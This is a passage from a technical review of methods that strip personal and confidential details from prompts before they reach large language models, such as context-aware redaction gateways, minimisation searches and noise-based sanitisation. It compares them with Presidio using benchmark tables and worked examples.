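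The gateway neutralised 89.9% of the trade secrets that a reader could work out from context, compared with 3.1% for Microsoft's Presidio. It also removed every direct personal identifier, while Presidio removed 52.6%. The trade secret comparison favours the gateway because Presidio detects names and fixed formats, and its standard settings weren't designed to find confidential projects. On deliberately difficult prompts, the gateway's success rate with personal data fell to 81.6%.

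Human reviewers also compared the answers to the original and altered prompts. A severe loss meant that the answer had become generic, or that the model refused or invented something because it lacked context. A moderate loss meant that the answer was sound but less precise. The table gives the percentage of prompts with each:

| Prompts | Gateway, severe | Gateway, moderate | Presidio, severe | Presidio, moderate |
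| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 everyday requests | 16.0 | 1.3 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 25 invented requests full of personal details | 28.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 |
| 27 difficult cases | 14.8 | 33.3 | 40.7 | 29.6 |

The gateway did much better on the difficult cases, many of which had long stories that Presidio broke up. It had severe losses on more of the requests full of personal details, but only seven prompts against four. Its 16% rate on everyday requests is more worrying, because many of those prompts had little to protect.

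Redaction that takes context into account avoids some needless damage to prompts. One user asked whether Russians and Siberians fled north when the Mongols invaded. Presidio replaced the peoples and places with tags, which made the question impossible to answer. The gateway identified the question as one about history and left it unchanged.

The gateway made a different mistake when a user couldn't activate PhotoMaster Pro X. It changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" but kept the error code, ACT_005. The code means something only for the original program, so the model gave generic advice. In another case, someone wanted to copy a named public code repository and send changes back. The gateway replaced the name with "a public repository", so the model could explain the procedure but not give the exact commands.

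The gateway is hard to use in practice because it needs a capable model on the user's side. Grötzner and Tippe tried three small models that run on ordinary computers, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and none could reliably recognise sensitive information from context. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate a strong local model, but anyone who copied that set-up would still send the unaltered prompt to an outside company, Google. The small models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Processing each prompt also took 14 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

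### Hiding only what the task does not need

All of these systems follow rules set in advance for each kind of detail. The alternative is to test which details a particular answer depends on. Pal's team at Amazon did this by hand when it left in the details its tasks depended on, and *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* automates the test. The paper's software can replace each detail with a numbered placeholder or a vaguer description, or keep the original.

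One example is a request for a travel plan. Four men want to visit Munnar and Thekkady in the Indian state of Kerala. They are flying from Hyderabad to Kochi on 25 January and returning on 28 January. The software has seven details to consider, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It hides one detail at a time and checks whether the answer is still good enough. If not, it tries a vaguer description of that detail. If that fails too, the detail stays in.
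2. It combines the most protective treatment that each detail tolerated on its own. Here, it describes Munnar and Thekkady vaguely and replaces the other five details with tags.
3. It tests the combined prompt. If the answer isn't good enough, it creates new versions, each of which reveals one detail slightly more.
4. A small model trained to compare the privacy of two prompts ranks the versions, and the software tests the most private one next. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until an answer passes.

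The third step is necessary because some details can substitute for each other. For example, a model may need a patient's age or date of birth, but not both. The travel example has 2² × 3⁵, or 972, possible versions, and the software stops at the first that works. The final prompt keeps Thekkady and both dates. It replaces Munnar with "a popular hill station in South India", describes the two airports' cities just as vaguely, and hides the name of the state.

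The researchers ran the search with nine models on real conversations that contained personal details. The table shows the percentage of details that each treatment covered in the final prompts, for six of the models:

| Model answering | Hidden behind a tag | Made vaguer | Left in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
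| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 |

Stronger models generally needed less information to answer well, but the Qwen model with seven billion parameters did better than Exaone with 32 billion. The test may explain part of the gap between strong and weak models. The software accepted a version of the prompt only if the model answered it as well as the original, and a very weak model may fail that check because its answers vary so much. The smallest model is also the easiest to run on people's own devices, where hiding details matters least.

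GPT-5 could still answer multiple-choice questions in medicine and law correctly when tags replaced 97.1% of the details. But the researchers used only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly five times in a row. These questions are probably easy, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

In a comparison involving 90 participants, people preferred answers to the original prompts only slightly more often than answers to the reduced ones (32.6% against 30.5% of judgements). In the remaining judgements, they found no difference. When the researchers relaxed the quality check by one point out of ten, the preference for the original rose to 42.5%, against 26.6% for the reduced version.

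These figures measure how much a user could have hidden, but the search can't yet protect an actual prompt. To judge whether an open-ended answer is good enough, the software needs the model's answer to the original prompt, so someone must already have sent that prompt to the model.

A user would need a model that can predict which details matter, and current models do this badly. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to choose directly, on one of the two collections of conversations, it replaced only 13.8% of the details with tags and 55.7% with vaguer descriptions, and kept 30.5%. Mistral Small replaced 97.1% with vaguer descriptions. Using descriptions this often reveals more than necessary, because the original details are easier to guess from descriptions than from tags. Two attacking models correctly guessed between 5.6% and 14.9% of the details replaced with descriptions, depending on the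 collection, and between 2.7% and 7.7% of those replaced with tags.

The search results could help train a better predictor. For most models, roughly 70% to 85% of the choices to hide a detail in ordinary conversations matched GPT-5's, so the predictor might not need to be trained from scratch for every new model. But it would also have to detect when hiding everything ruins the answer, which the researchers say happens often.

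### Predicting the damage before sending

Users can also run a small local model to check whether an altered prompt is still worth sending. *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* (Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a method that adds noise to every token. The method represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space, moves the point at random and replaces the token with one near the new position.

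Replacing details can make text unreadable and still reveal personal information. In one example, "Emily Carter" became "Rachel guiName", but her date of birth changed by only one day and her email address still contained "carter". With more noise, the text turned into a jumble of foreign and unprintable characters.

Users also cannot tell from the noise setting how much damage to expect. At one setting, a fifth of the altered news articles led to summaries that scored below 0.25 for similarity to the original article, and another fifth scored above 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

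Carpentier and colleagues therefore had a model with at most about a billion parameters summarise both the original and the altered text on the user's machine. A statistical program compared the two summaries and the two texts, and predicted how well a large model would do with the altered text. If the program predicts a poor result, the user can try less noise or keep the small model's summary of the original, which never leaves the machine.

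Without the local model, predictions based on the noise setting alone were far too optimistic for 19% of prompts in the least favourable case. The best set-up cut this to 7%, which is why the researchers say their method saves up to 12% of prompts from waste. In that set-up, however, the local model also corrected the altered text before the large model read it. Prediction without correction reduced the share by at most five percentage points. The study covered only summaries, and a bad summary is easier to predict than a wrong answer caused by one missing date.

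### Choosing a replacement for the task

The right choice depends on what the answer takes from the detail. A hospital or company could start from its commonest requests:

| Request | What the model needs | A suitable choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish an email to two colleagues | Who is who | Numbered placeholders, restored afterwards |
| Check the layout of a form | Values in the right format | Encrypted values, restored afterwards |
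| Suggest a savings plan | Rough amounts in the right proportion | A little noise, applied to linked numbers together |
| Advise on a dispute at work | The kind of employer and job | Vaguer descriptions |
| Explain an error code | The exact program and code | Keep both and hide the licence key |
| Find a pharmacy | The neighbourhood | Keep the area and hide the name and house number |

It should then retest the choice when it changes models, because GPT-4o and Llama responded differently to the same tags. A weak model may also need details that a strong one does not.

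### Losses that replacement cannot repair

Some questions can't be answered without the true value. *Prϵϵmpt* mentions a user who asks about a product by its code. Replacing the code would make the question about a different product, and hiding it would leave the model unable to tell which product the user means. The same problem arises when a patient asks about the side effects of a particular drug.

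Surrogates can add false information even when the task doesn't seem to depend on a name. Suppose software changes "Marco arrived late" to "Julia arrived late" before a model translates it into French. The model writes "Julia est arrivée en retard". When the software restores the original name, the sentence becomes "Marco est arrivée en retard", which wrongly keeps the feminine ending.

False cues about origin are harder to notice. One of Jathanna's test queries comes from a user named Ahmed Al-Rashidi, and a random name generator could replace his name with Ashley Wise. If he then asked why landlords never answer his applications, the model would have less reason to mention discrimination. A false location can lead the model to apply another state's law, as well as suggest the wrong pharmacies.

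Yermilov and colleagues chose surrogate names that matched the gender and language of origin of the originals, which would prevent the mistakes with Marco and Ahmed. But these surrogates still reveal the person's likely gender and background to the model, which some users may want to hide. Surrogates can also contradict facts outside the text. Yermilov and colleagues give the example of a US president called John Smith, when no president has had that name.

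Every method also depends on finding the details first. The mathematical guarantee in Prϵϵmpt covers only what the detector marks, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem. A missed name can damage the answer as well as the person's privacy. If software replaces "Ruth Cole" with "Nora Blake" but misses "Cole" in the next sentence, the text seems to describe two patients. The real surname is harder to spot among invented names than among tags, but this offers little protection if the reader already knows someone named Cole.

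Sometimes a prompt is sensitive even though no single word in it is. *Prϵϵmpt* gives the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage". If the user wants to know how to help her, any rewriting that hid the abuse would prevent a useful answer, because the advice depends on it. The user could still ask a model running on their own machine, though its advice may be worse.
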